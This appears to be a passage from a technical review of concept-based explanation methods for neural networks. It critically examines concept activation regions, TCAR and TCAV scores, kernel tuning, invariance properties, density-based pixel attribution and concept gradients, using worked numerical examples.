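The density remains useful because it varies smoothly, whereas the classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. But the density can disagree with the classifier. Crabbé's published code fits the classifier, then tunes a kernel width on the same training examples. According to the paper, this tuning makes the sign of the density match the labels as well as possible. A picture inside the region can therefore have a negative density. If the tuning counts each example's similarity to itself, it could also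 favour a kernel so narrow that it memorises the training examples.

### Choosing the kernel, the set size and the hyperparameters

The evidence for the RBF kernel comes mainly from a comparison with the Matérn and other kernels on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe the RBF kernel as often the most interesting option in their experiments. They used default hyperparameters, including the kernel widths, so a Matérn kernel with a better width might have closed the gap.

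They also varied the number of examples on MNIST, with ten runs for each size. Accuracy levelled off at about 200 positives and 200 negatives, and they advise collecting examples until accuracy stops improving. The number 200 is not a general rule, because each MNIST concept covers at most seven digits, so 200 positives include plenty of each. If a concept were spread over 50 clusters, 200 positives would give an average of only four examples per cluster, and the classifier needs examples from a cluster to include it.

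They tuned the classifier with Bayesian optimisation, which picks the next settings to try based on earlier results. They split each concept set into a training and a validation part, and searched over the type of kernel, its width and the penalty for errors. They did this separately for each concept on a network that recognises bird species. At the layer before the output, both the tuned and the default classifiers had an average accuracy of 93 per cent, with a margin of 0.2 points. This is probably partly because the default width already follows the spread of the activations. They don't claim that the result holds generally, and they tested only one layer of one network. Tuning takes little compute with 400 examples, so it still makes sense to do it.

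### How much more accurate the regions were

In their main experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared RBF classifiers with linear ones on three networks:

- a small convolutional network that recognises the digits in MNIST, with the concepts "loop", "vertical line", "horizontal line" and "curvature";
- a small convolutional network that labels heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs) as normal or abnormal, with four types of abnormal beat as concepts;
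- Inception-v3, a large image network fine-tuned to tell apart the 200 bird species of the CUB dataset, with 112 visual attributes such as wing colour as concepts.

For each concept and layer, they fitted both classifiers to 200 positives and 200 negatives and tested them on 100 held-out examples. They did ten runs for the digits and heartbeats but not for the birds.

The RBF classifiers were ahead on all eight digit and heartbeat concepts, so their overall lead was not due to a few easy ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar pool all the concepts in their box plots of the results. The lowest accuracy marked on the scale is 75 per cent for digits, 70 per cent for heartbeats and 50 per cent, the level of guessing, for birds.

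They attribute the wider lead in the deepest layers to those layers being narrow, which can be checked against the network descriptions in their appendix. For instance, the first layer of the digit network applies 5 by 5 filters to a 28 by 28 image, which leaves a 24 by 24 grid. Pooling reduces this to 12 by 12, so with 16 channels the activation has 2,304 numbers.

| Network | Layer | Numbers in the activation | Enough dimensions to fit any labelling of 400 examples? |
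|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | First convolution | 2,304 | Yes |
| Digits | Second convolution | 512 | Yes |
| Digits | First linear layer | 10 | No |
| Digits | Second linear layer | 5 | No |
| Heartbeats | First convolution | 1,488 | Yes |
| Heartbeats | Second convolution | 2,944 | Yes |
| Heartbeats | Third convolution | 2,944 | Yes |
| Heartbeats | Linear layer | 32 | No |
| Birds | Layer before the output | 2,048 | Yes |

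The explanation fits the digits and heartbeats, where the last layers are very small. In the last hidden layer for digits, ten clusters share five dimensions, and by Cover's formula a hyperplane can produce at most 764 of the 1,024 possible groupings of ten points. A concept that covers several digits can easily be one of the groupings a hyperplane cannot produce, like "striped" in the plane. But this is evidence about the network as much as about concepts in general, since few image classifiers have a five-dimensional layer before the output.

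The last layer of the network used for birds has five times as many dimensions as there were training examples, so a hyperplane could have fitted any labels, and width can't explain the gap. The linear classifiers fell short on new examples, where their performance depends heavily on how they were trained.

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained the linear classifiers by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 passes through the data and otherwise scikit-learn's defaults. They report no tuning. The RBF classifiers in the main comparison also used defaults, but Crabbé and van der Schaar later checked that tuning these gained nothing, and they describe no such check for the linear ones. The RBF default also adjusts to the scale of the activations, unlike a preset learning rate and penalty. Other software routinely tunes the linear classifier. For example, detoxai, a code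 library that computes CAVs, tries ten penalty strengths from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁴ for its linear support vector machine.

The lack of tuning matters most in wide layers, where many hyperplanes fit the training examples and the penalty determines which one is chosen. With 400 examples and only five or ten dimensions, the penalty has little effect. The kernel classifier's advantage in the last layers for digits and heartbeats is therefore fairly good evidence that the boundary needs to curve, and its advantage for birds is weaker evidence.

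The one comparison with exact averages for both methods gives a similar result. Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated the bird experiment at the layer before the output of a fine-tuned ResNet-50, which also has 2,048 numbers. The RBF classifiers averaged 89 per cent and the linear ones 87 per cent, each with a margin of one point. If these margins are independent standard errors, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the true difference could be zero. Both methods used the same concepts, so a paired comparison might be more conclusive. Better tuning of the linear classifiers could plausibly remove the difference.

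The choice of concepts also affects what the accuracy means. For digits, each concept is a list of classes, so "loop" covers 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9, and "vertical line" covers 1, 4 and 7. "Curvature" covers the other seven digits, which makes it the same task as "vertical line" with the labels swapped, so the four concepts give only three distinct tests. The bird concepts were also chosen for their unambiguous link to species. A classifier that recognises species can find the right answer for "yellow wings" even if the layer doesn't represent yellow. Since deeper layers sort pictures by class, this would also make the accuracy of the regions rise with depth. A stricter test would leave some yellow-winged species out of the concept set and check whether the region still includes them.

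The heartbeat concepts avoid this problem because they are finer than the network's classes. The network was trained only to separate normal beats from abnormal ones, so its training labels did not identify the type of abnormality. But one of the four types, fusion beats, makes up 0.7 per cent of the training data. Crabbé and van der Schaar balanced the types with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones, and drew the concept sets from this training data. Some of the positives were therefore probably blends of other positives, although the test beats came from the original test data. It is unclear which classifier this favours.

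In a smaller experiment with text, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then fitted a region for "positive adjective" to 90 sentences that contained one and 90 random lines of poetry that did not. The concept classifier got 87 per cent of 60 held-out examples right. This result is less informative because they give no linear result for comparison, and because the negatives all came from poems, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell verse from prose.

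Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude from the low accuracy in early layers that these concepts can't reliably describe what happens there. They suggest training such layers with an extra objective that pulls the positives together and pushes the negatives away. This would change the network, but the region was meant to explain the network as it is.

### Rotations, shifts and stretches

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that rotating, reflecting or shifting the activation space doesn't change explanations built with a radial kernel. A kernel is radial if it depends only on the distance between two activations, as the RBF kernel does. The first part of a network can apply any combination of these transformations to its activations, and the second part can start by undoing it, without changing the network's outputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that the explanations should also stay the same,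 because concept explanations describe the geometry of the layer.

Each similarity depends only on a distance, and τ preserves distances, so the similarities don't change. The activations enter the support vector classifier's objective only through their similarities and don't appear in its constraints, so the same weights are optimal. The density and the constant β depend only on the weights and the similarities, so the density at τ(h) equals the original density at h, and β is unchanged. Every activation therefore keeps its score, and the new region is the image of the original region under τ.

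The result assumes a fixed kernel width, but scikit-learn's default width depends on the variance of all the activation values. If every activation in the four-animal layout moves by 3 along the first axis, that variance rises from 1 to 3.25, γ falls from 0.5 to 0.15, and the density at the tiger falls from 0.37 to 0.11. The boundary keeps its position relative to the examples here because the layout is symmetric, but with real data it would generally shift. A rotation can also change the default width unless the average activation is zero. The result holds again if the width is set from the distances between examples, for instance from their median.

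Invariance to rotations and shifts of the activations is no reason to prefer a region to a vector, because a linear support vector machine has it too. If the activations rotate, the best weight vector rotates with them and keeps its length. If they shift, the constant b changes to cancel the shift. Every picture keeps its score in both cases. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel in their own work on prostate cancer. Their proof of invariance doesn't cover that kernel, which is not radial, but the classifier is invariant anyway.

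Neither method is invariant to general invertible linear maps, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it. Suppose there is one positive at (2, 0), one negative at (0, 1), and a new activation at (0, 0). With one example of each kind, both a linear and an RBF support vector machine choose the class of the nearer example, here the negative. If we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by three and have the next layer divide it by three, the network's outputs stay the same. But the negative moves to (0, 3), so the positive is now nearer and both classifiers change their answer.

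Such stretches are more relevant to common networks than rotations are. In a ReLU layer, tripling the weights and bias that feed one channel and dividing the weights applied to its output by three leaves the network's function unchanged. Reordering the channels also leaves it unchanged. The proof covers reordering because it preserves distances, but it doesn't cover rescaling a channel, which changes them. A rotation generally produces activations that a ReLU layer couldn't output, because some of them would be negative.

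Dividing each channel by its standard deviation over a large sample of pictures removes the effect of rescaling but loses the invariance to rotation. Whitening transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. If the original activations vary in every direction, applying any invertible linear map to them doesn't change the distances between the whitened activations. But whitening also magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary, and these may contain mostly noise.

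## Scoring classes and input features with a concept region

A fitted region can be used to judge whether a concept is present in one picture at a time. To explain a network, a user needs to connect those judgments to the network's classes and input pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a score for each class, a score for each pair of concepts, and a heat map for each picture.

### How classifier errors enter the TCAR score

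The classifier's mistakes carry over into the TCAR score, the share of a class's pictures that fall inside the region. Suppose the classifier accepts 93 per cent of the pictures that show the concept and 7 per cent of those that don't, which would fit the average accuracy of 93 per cent for birds at the layer before the output. If a share p of a class shows the concept, the expected score is

0.93p + 0.07(1 − p) = 0.07 + 0.86p.

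Scores range from 0.07 for a class that never shows the concept to 0.93 for a class that always shows it. A user who knows both error rates can subtract 0.07 from the score and divide by 0.86, so a score of 0.25 corresponds to a true share of about 0.21.

This correction works only if the error rates are the same in every class. An average false-positive rate of 7 per cent could also mean that the classifier accepts every picture of a few species and none of the others, in which case those few species would score 1 instead of 0. Small classes also add noise. The bird dataset has about 30 test pictures per species, so a 7 per cent error rate produces about two false positives on average, and a species could easily score 0.13 without showing the concept.

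### Overlap between two concepts

To compare two concepts, Crabbé and van der Schaar divide the number of pictures that fall inside both concept regions by the number that fall inside at least one. This ratio is the Jaccard index, a standard measure of overlap between sets. The five digits with a loop are all among the seven with curvature. If each region contained exactly the pictures that show its concept, and the digits were equally common, the index would be 5/7, or about 0.71. "Loop" and "vertical line" have no digits in common, so their index would be 0. The scores Crabbé and van der Schaar computed for the digit network also link loops with curvature.

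The index needs a baseline because unrelated concepts can overlap by chance. Two unrelated concepts that each hold for half of the pictures share a quarter of them and together cover three quarters, which gives an index of 0.33. The index can also be low when one region contains the other. If all 10 pictures with "tiger stripes" are among the 100 pictures with "stripes", the index is only 0.1. Reporting the share of each region's pictures that fall in the other (here 1 and 0.1) makes the containment visible.

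### Agreement with human annotations

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the class scores against human labels. For every class-concept pair, they computed the TCAR and TCAV scores at the layer before the output, using the whole test set. They correlated each score with the true share of the class's examples that show the concept.

| Network | Class–concept pairs | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
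|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40 | 1.00 | .60 |
| Heartbeats | 8 | .99 | .74 |
| Birds | 22,400 | .86 | .52 |

Some of the TCAV scores look plainly wrong as descriptions of the classes. For example, they link American crows with yellow wings and miss the curvature of the digit 2. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the networks learned the concepts as intended, and that TCAV suggests they did not.

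The TCAR correlations are less impressive than they look because a consistent linear bias doesn't lower a correlation. Scores of 0.07 + 0.86p, where p is the true share, would still have a correlation of exactly 1.00 with p. The .86 for birds therefore suggests that errors there fall unevenly across species and concepts, since an even error rate would have left the correlation close to 1.

For digits, the test is easy because each concept is a list of classes, so the true share is always 0 or 1. If the network separates the ten digits and the region covers the right five clusters, the correlation is near perfect even if no part of the network responds to loops. The heartbeat result is more informative about the layer because those concepts are finer than the network's classes. But it uses only eight class-concept pairs, and in four of them the class is "normal", where the true share should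 be zero.

A more basic problem with the TCAV comparison is that the true share is what TCAR estimates. An accurate concept classifier therefore has to do well on this test, while TCAV was built to measure something else.

### Presence is not importance

TCAR uses only the part of the network up to the chosen layer. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, one for the shape of a cow and one for grass, and 90 per cent of cow pictures show grass. In one network the cow output equals the first number, and in another it equals the sum of the two. The TCAR score of "grass" for cows is about 0.9 in both. Yet moving a cow from a meadow to a beach would leave the cow output unchanged in the first network and lower it in the second. The conceptual sensitivity in the direction (0, 1) is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second.

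*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* describes a real case in which a concept is common but not important. A network sorted images of the gut into normal and abnormal, and surgical instruments appeared in both groups. Across 20 pairs of positive and negative example sets, "polyp" always had a TCAV score of 1 for the abnormal class, and "instrument" was not significant. With an accurate concept region for "instrument", each class's TCAR score would equal the share of its images that contain an instrument. A doctor who mistook that score for a measure of importance would wrongly suspect that the network relies on instruments.

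The TCAV correlations in the comparison are therefore hard to interpret, because a low TCAV score for a concept that is present can be correct. In the digit network, a linear map turns the last hidden layer into ten outputs, and the softmax function turns those into probabilities. Crabbé and van der Schaar define sensitivity with the class probability, whose gradient points from the weighted average of the rival classes' weight vectors towards the class's own weight vector. More curvature therefore raises the probability of "2" only if it raises the output for 2 more than it raises, on average, the outputs for the digits that the network confuses with 2, and six of the nine other digits are curved too.

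TCAV also works poorly at this layer. If sensitivity uses the raw output instead of the probability, every picture has the same gradient. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) notes that, as a result, each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1 in the last layer of two convolutional networks that classify skin lesions. If the network ignores the concept, the sensitivity is close to zero, and the random choice of negatives determines its sign for all pictures at once. A single run could thus give crows a score of 1 for yellow wings by chance.

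Wenkmann and Garreau show that using more random examples as negatives reduces the variance of the sensitivity but may not reduce the variance of the TCAV score, because pictures with zero sensitivity keep switching sign. Averaging the score over s independent runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/s. The melanoma audit used 20 runs per concept and compared them with 20 runs in which both sets were random. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe no such repetition for the TCAV scores in their comparison, so some of the gap may come from noise that a standard TCAV analysis would have averaged out or flagged.

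They also tested robustness by changing each pixel of the digit images by less than 0.1, in the way that shifted the network's prediction most. The correlation between TCAR and the true shares stayed at .99 with a fifth of the test images altered and was still .90 with all of them altered. For birds, replacing the background with a random scene lowered the correlation only from .86 to .82. They take this as a sign that the explanations are robust. But if the altered pixels made the network call a 3 an 8, the explanation of its answer should change too. They don't report how many answers changed, so the result mainly shows that the region still detects the concept, rather than how important the concept is to the prediction.

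### The slope of the density as a local concept vector

Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a way to bring the rest of the network back in. They treat the gradient of the concept density ρ, which points to where the density rises fastest, as a local concept vector and define the sensitivity of class k as

∇ρ(h) · ∇lₖ(h).

If the kernel is the dot product, ∇ρ is the same everywhere and equals the mean of the positives minus the mean of the negatives, which is one of the usual ways to compute a CAV.

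With the RBF kernel, the concept vector can differ between pictures. In the four-animal layout, with tigers at (1, 1) and zebras at (−1, −1), the density gradient is (0.117, 0.117) at the tiger and (−0.117, −0.117) at the zebra. If the tiger output is h₁ + h₂ and the zebra output is −h₁ − h₂, both sensitivities are +0.23. A single concept vector could not make both sensitivities positive, because the two outputs have opposite gradients.

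Problems start a little further out, because the density peaks at about (1.2, 1.2) along the diagonal and then falls as activations move away from the examples. For a tiger at (1.5, 1.5), the gradient is (−0.14, −0.14), so the sensitivity of the tiger output is −0.28. The density measures how close a picture is to typical striped pictures, and a very stripy tiger may be far from them. A CAV has no such peak, since w · h + b keeps growing in the direction of w.

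This could spoil a class score built on the new sensitivity. If a class forms a cluster around a peak of the density, the local vectors point inwards from all sides. The class output may rise steadily across the cluster, yet only about half of the pictures would have positive sensitivity, and a share near 0.5 usually indicates that the concept has no consistent effect.

Crabbé and van der Schaar write that this sensitivity makes every interpretation offered by CAVs available for regions too. They report no experiment with it, and Crabbé's published code lists none. Bai and colleagues' concept gradients also use a local direction, but take it from a trained concept model.

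### Attributing the density to pixels

Crabbé and van der Schaar did test another use of the density, which is finding the pixels that matter for a concept such as "striped". Standard attribution methods give each pixel a share of the credit for a class output, but they work for any function that turns a picture into one number. Crabbé and van der Schaar apply such a method to ρ(g(x)), the concept density of the picture's activation.

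Their experiments use Integrated Gradients. The method starts from a baseline picture x̄ that carries no information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual picture x. The score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line),

where F is the function to explain. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x̄), a property known as completeness. It holds for any differentiable F, so it holds for the density too. If a black image has density 0.05 and a picture of an 8 has density 0.45 for "loop", the pixel scores sum to 0.40. Pixels with positive scores move the activation towards the concept's examples, and pixels with negative scores move it away.

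The choice of baseline affects what the scores explain. Black images and flat signals are reasonable baselines for digits and heartbeats. Backgrounds vary in bird photographs, so Crabbé and van der Schaar use a heavily blurred copy of the same photograph. A blurred yellow bird is still yellow, so its density for "yellow wings" may already be high, and the scores would then explain only the small difference in density between the photograph and its blurred copy.

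The classifier's output can't serve as F because it jumps at the boundary and has a gradient of zero everywhere else. The weighted sum s(h) that determines this output is smooth with an RBF kernel, and attributing it would explain the region directly. Crabbé and van der Schaar don't describe trying this. Their first version used a density built only from the support vectors, which often gave scores close to zero.

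They suggest that the fast decay of the RBF kernel causes this. With κ = exp(−0.5 d²), the similarity is 0.14 at a distance of 2 and 0.000004 at a distance of 5. A picture far from every support vector therefore has almost no density or gradient. Using all the positives and negatives makes it more likely that at least one lies nearby. To limit the extra computation, they cap each set at 250 examples and store the activations.

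They tune the kernel width of the density separately, with 1,000 trials, so the heat map explains a different function from the one that defines the region. In the earlier example with few tigers among the positives, TCAR would count a tiger as striped, but its pixel scores, measured from a baseline with zero density, would sum to a negative number, which a reader could take as evidence against stripes. Tuning the width makes such conflicts rarer but can't rule them out. Before reading a heat map, a user can check that the density and the classifier agree on that picture.

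Crabbé and van der Schaar require that these scores differ from ordinary attributions for the class, and that two concepts have similar scores only if people identify them by similar features. On all three datasets, the scores' correlation with the ordinary attributions was below .25 in absolute value. The scores for most pairs of concepts were also weakly correlated. The exceptions were "loop" and "curvature", at .71, and "striped back" and "solid back" in birds, which Crabbé and van der Schaar describe as negatively correlated but print as .86, without a minus sign.

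Random heat maps would meet the first requirement. The second is more demanding, but the correlation between "loop" and "curvature" may come partly from how the densities are built, because every loop digit is also a curvature digit and the two sets of positives overlap heavily. Neither requirement tests whether removing the highlighted pixels removes the concept. Some of the bird maps for breast colour highlight pixels outside the breast. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this surprising and suggest training concept classifiers on images with the relevant body part outlined. These maps are less surprising if the concept region detects species, since the whole bird then helps to identify the concept.

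In a small experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar used the density as a graded measure of a concept. They trained a self-explaining network, which learns its own concepts and gives each a relevance for every picture, on images of digits. They then correlated the relevance of its five learned concepts with the densities of their four human concepts. One learned concept correlated with "vertical line" (.71), another with "horizontal line" (.71) and a third with "loop" (.57). The other two did not correlate strongly with any human concept. These correlations help a user name what such a network has learned, but they give no evidence about how a network uses the human concepts.

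### The prostate cancer network

Crabbé and van der Schaar use their prostate cancer network to illustrate a scientific use of the method, checking whether a network has rediscovered established knowledge, here the five grades that doctors use. They found that the grade classifiers were highly accurate, that the patients who died overlapped more with the regions for higher grades, and that the two Gleason scores influenced the densities most. They conclude that the network identifies the grades in a way that agrees with the medical literature.

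The experiment provides little evidence about the benefit of curved regions because it used a linear kernel. Each "region" was one side of a hyperplane, so the classifier had a weight vector and the researchers could have computed an ordinary TCAV score from it.

The accuracy is also weaker evidence of discovery than it seems. The grade follows from the two Gleason scores by a fixed rule:

- Grade 1: the scores sum to 6 or less.
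- Grade 2: the first is 3 and the second is 4.
- Grade 3: the first is 4 and the second is 3.
- Grade 4: the scores sum to 8.
- Grade 5: the scores sum to 9 or more.

The network's five input variables, which include both Gleason scores, are encoded as 21 numbers, with a separate number for each value of a categorical variable. If the Gleason scores are encoded this way, a hyperplane can separate grade 3 in the raw input by requiring both "first score is 4" and "second score is 3". A linear classifier might therefore have found some of the grades from the raw input alone. Crabbé and van der Schaar report no comparison with the raw input or with an untrained network, either of which would have shown how much the training contributed.

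Like every TCAR score, the link with mortality does not show that the network relies on the concept. Men with higher grades die of prostate cancer more often, so a score that counts patients by their recorded outcome will show the link whether or not the network relies on the grade. Counting them by predicted outcome would at least describe the network's predictions, but a feature correlated with the grade could still produce the pattern. A sensitivity measure addresses reliance more directly, and the linear classifier made one available.

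### Later applications

Later researchers have used concept regions mainly as classifiers, without computing TCAR scores. *In Search of Meaning*, a small pilot study by Bíla and Farkaš, fitted regions at every layer of a three-layer digit network, both for human concepts and for clusters that an algorithm found in the activations. Accuracy rose with depth for both, and the clusters were easier to classify than the concepts. The clusters' advantage is nearly guaranteed, because a clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together, and an RBF classifier works best on such groups. The size of the gap still gives some idea of how far human concepts depart from the layer's own groupings.

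Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, applied concept regions to larger networks, including the image models data2vec and ViT and the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They collected examples of concepts such as "fruit" and "sport" from Wikimedia Commons and Wikipedia, and reused Crabbé and van der Schaar's code, typically with 200 positive and 200 negative examples. Vectors and regions gave very similar results, and in later layers the two classifiers agreed on more than 80 per cent of examples.

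The class scores could still differ at that level of agreement. Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of examples if their errors were independent. The similar accuracy is more informative. These models have 768 numbers per token in each layer, which is more than the number of training examples, while regions showed their clearest advantage in the original experiments in layers of 5 to 32 numbers.

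Tětková and colleagues found one difference between regions and linear classifiers when they applied classifiers for a broad concept, such as "motor vehicle", to examples of narrower ones, such as "minivan" and "tow truck". In later layers, the narrower examples often fell inside the broader concept's region, while the linear classifiers' results varied greatly from layer to layer. The researchers conclude that regions capture semantic structure better, and that CAVs are more stable as directions than as classifiers.

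This fits the idea that a region can cover several clusters, but the share of minivans that a classifier accepts depends on its threshold as well as the shape of its boundary. A classifier that accepted everything would score perfectly. Setting both classifiers to the same false-positive rate on unrelated pictures would show how much of the difference comes from the curved boundary.

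## Computing concept gradients through a nonlinear concept model

The slope of the concept density gives every picture its own concept vector, but the size of the resulting sensitivity is hard to interpret. For example, a user who sees a sensitivity of +0.23 for a tiger can't work out how much more striped it would have to become to raise the tiger output by a given amount. A concept gradient replaces the density with a trained concept model and estimates how much the output changes per unit of the concept.

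The method appears in a preprint by Bai and colleagues and in a peer-reviewed paper by Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023), *Concept Gradients*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR. Both use the same formula, but the later version drops two experiments, a test with known answers and a comparison with another nonlinear method, and reports much lower scores on bird pictures.

### Dividing one slope by another

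Suppose a layer holds a single number h, the concept model is c(h) = h² and the class output is l(h) = 3h². At h = 2, the class output rises by 12 per unit of h and the concept by 4, so the output rises by 12/4 = 3 per unit of the concept. This is the chain rule:

dl/dc = l′(h) / c′(h)

The answer is correct because l is three times c. At h = 0 the concept has zero slope, and the ratio doesn't exist.

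In a layer with many numbers, both slopes are gradients, and there is no ordinary way to divide by a vector. Bai and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse, which extends division to vectors and matrices that have no ordinary inverse. The pseudo-inverse of a single vector is the vector divided by its squared length, so the concept gradient (CG) is

CG(h) = ∇c(h) · ∇l(h) / |∇c(h)|².

For example, if ∇c = (3, 4) and ∇l = (2, 1), their dot product is 10 and the squared length of ∇c is 25, so the concept gradient is 10/25 = 0.4. Moving the activation by ∇c/25 = (0.12, 0.16) gives the same answer, because it raises the concept by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the output by 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.4.

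For a linear concept model with weight vector w, the concept gradient is the conceptual sensitivity divided by the length of w.

### Choosing the shortest step

Many different steps raise a concept by the same amount but can have different effects on the output. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the representation has two numbers, h₁ for colour and h₂ for shape. The concept is colour, so c = h₁, and the output is h₁ − h₂. The steps (1, 0) and (1, α) both raise colour by one unit, but the first raises the output by 1 and the second changes it by 1 − α, which can be any number.

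They prove that, as in this example, any smooth rule that turns a concept value back into an activation has a derivative equal to the pseudo-inverse plus an arbitrary component orthogonal to the concept's gradient. They set this component to zero, which gives the shortest step, because they want the step to change the concept and keep everything unrelated to it fixed.

The choice makes no difference if the output depends on the layer only through the concept, that is, if l(h) = p(c(h)) for some function p. The gradient of l is then p′ times the gradient of c, so every step that raises the concept by one unit has the same effect, p′. Bai and colleagues describe this case as exact recovery. But the output for a bird species or an animal rarely depends on one concept alone, so the choice usually matters.

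Two perpendicular directions in a layer can still be related across images. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, the shortest step that raises the best detector, c = h₁ − h₂, by one unit is (0.5, −0.5). A zebra output equal to h₂ therefore has a concept gradient of −0.5, although adding real stripes would leave it unchanged. Like a CAV, the formula uses the direction that detects a concept, which can differ from the direction that adds it, and a more accurate concept model would not fix this.

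For this reason, one claim in the published version seems too strong. Bai and colleagues write that the inner product behind a CAV captures correlation rather than causation, and they present the concept gradient as a remedy. But the concept gradient is the same inner product with a different divisor, and it measures the effect of the concept only if the shortest step is the change that the concept would cause. Their appendix more cautiously states that predicting the effect of larger changes requires interventions.

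### What counts as one unit of a concept

The divisor matters when comparing concepts. Bai and colleagues construct an output y = 0.1x₀ + x₁ with concepts c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₁, so the second concept has ten times the effect of the first. A hidden layer scales the first input down by a factor of 100, giving h₀ = 0.01x₀ and h₁ = x₁. In terms of this layer, c₀ = 100h₀, c₁ = h₁ and y = 10h₀ + h₁, so the gradient of y with respect to h is (10, 1).

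| | c₀ | c₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the concept | (100, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Product with the gradient of y | 1,000 | 1 |
| Divided by the length, as for a CAV | 10 | 1 |
| Divided by the squared length | 0.1 | 1 |
| True effect on y | 0.1 | 1 |

The conceptual sensitivity ranks the concepts in the wrong order because a step of length one in the hidden layer corresponds to a very large change in x₀. Dividing by the squared length corrects for this.

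The correction works here because each concept depends on only one of the layer's numbers. Suppose instead that c = h₁ + h₂ and the output is h₁, which gives a concept gradient of 0.5. If the layer multiplied h₁ by three and the next layer divided it by three, the network would compute the same function, but the concept gradient would fall to 0.1. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the representation and leave a method without this dependence to future work.

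The units also depend on how the user trains the concept model. Labels that are only "striped" and "not striped" don't fix the size of one unit of "striped". Doubling a classifier's weights leaves its labels unchanged, but makes it more confident and halves the concept gradient. On separable examples, an unpenalised linear classifier's weights grow without limit during training, which pushes the concept gradient towards zero. Conceptual sensitivity doesn't have this problem because it scales w to length one.

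The concept gradient also depends on whether the user differentiates the concept model's probability or the score before the final sigmoid. If the concept model outputs a probability p, its slope contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Dividing by that slope makes the concept gradient about 25 times larger at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, even if the score's gradient is the same. Using the score avoids this. For concepts with a natural scale, such as the perimeter of a cell, the units have a clear meaning, and the user can sometimes write the concept as a formula instead of training a model.

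### The concept density as a concept model

The sensitivity that Crabbé and van der Schaar propose for regions, ∇ρ(h) · ∇lₖ(h), is a concept gradient without the division by |∇ρ(h)|², if the concept density ρ serves as the concept model. Dividing gives the change in the class output per unit of density. It never changes the sign, so it does not affect the share of a class's images with a positive score.

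The division changes how the values should be interpreted. At the tiger in the four-animal layout, the squared length of the density gradient is 0.027, so the sensitivity of 0.23 becomes a concept gradient of about 8.5 per unit of density. But the density at the tiger is only 0.37 and never gets far above that, so no change in the activation can raise it by a full unit. Close to the peak of the density, the slope is almost zero and the concept gradient becomes very large.

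A trained concept model's score can also have peaks, but it can instead keep rising as stripes become more pronounced. The kernel density needs only a few hundred examples and no further training. A concept model needs more data but can give a more sensible slope far from the examples.

### Explaining several concepts at once

The pseudo-inverse also works for several concepts together. The gradients of the concept outputs form the columns of a matrix, and multiplying the pseudo-inverse of this matrix by the gradient of the class output gives one score per concept. When no column is a linear combination of the others, these scores are the weights that make the weighted sum of the concept gradients the best least-squares approximation of the class gradient. This is in effect a regression of the class gradient on the concept gradients, with one data point for each activation in the layer.

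The joint scores can look strange. Bai and colleagues take y = x₀ + x₁ with the concepts c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. The only way to write y in terms of the two concepts is y = −9c₀ + 10c₁, so the joint scores are −9 and 10. Treated separately, c₀ scores 1 and c₁ scores

(1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) / (1² + 0.1²) = 1.1/1.01 ≈ 1.09.

(Both versions of the paper print 1.01 for this, which is the divisor.)

A joint score measures the effect of changing one concept while the others stay fixed. To raise c₀ by one unit without changing c₁, x₀ has to rise by 1 and x₁ has to fall by 10, so y falls by 9. The separate score measures the effect of a step that raises c₀ and lets c₁ change too. Both are correct, just as a regression with one explanatory variable and a regression with two can give opposite signs for the same variable.

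Small errors in the gradients of two similar concepts also produce large errors in their joint scores. If the 0.1 in the example were 0.05, the joint scores would be −19 and 20, while the separate scores would hardly change. Adding a concept to the list can change the joint scores of all the others. Bai and colleagues recommend treating concepts separately, on the grounds that this agrees better with human labels.

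### Training the concept model and choosing the layer

Bai and colleagues build the concept model out of the network they want to explain:

1. Copy the network, give the copy outputs for the concepts, and freeze its weights.
2. Unfreeze the last layer, train it on the concept labels until it converges, and measure its accuracy on validation examples.
3. Unfreeze the layer before it, train again, and repeat until the accuracy stops rising.
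4. Take both gradients at the activation that enters the earliest unfrozen layer. Up to this point the two networks are identical, so both gradients refer to the same numbers.
5. Compute the concept gradient for each picture. For a class score, take the share of the class's pictures with a positive concept gradient, as TCAV does.

If only the final linear layer is unfrozen, the concept model is linear in its inputs and the method reduces to a CAV up to scale. Unfreezing more layers allows a more nonlinear boundary. The user can see how much accuracy each extra layer adds, so the procedure also tests whether the concept is linearly separable.

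It also explains why Bai and colleagues choose as late a layer as they can. They hypothesise that the best layer holds all the information needed to predict the concept and as little else as possible. If there is surplus information, the concept model and the network may use different parts of it, in which case their gradients don't line up. Suppose a layer has two numbers that both equal the amount of red, so h = (r, r), and the class output equals h₁. One more unit of red raises the output by 1. A concept model that uses only the second number, c = h₂, predicts red perfectly but gives a concept gradient of zero. A model that averages the two numbers gives the correct value of 1. Starting the concept model from the network's own weights makes it more likely that both use the same numbers, but doesn't guarantee it.

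The gradients of the concept model varied more from run to run when fine-tuning started at an earlier layer, in a test with five random seeds on the Inception-v3 bird network. Wenkmann and Garreau mention concept gradients as a generalisation of CAVs, but their variance proofs cover logistic regression, support vector machines and differences of means. The proofs therefore don't show how many examples a fine-tuned concept model needs for a stable result.

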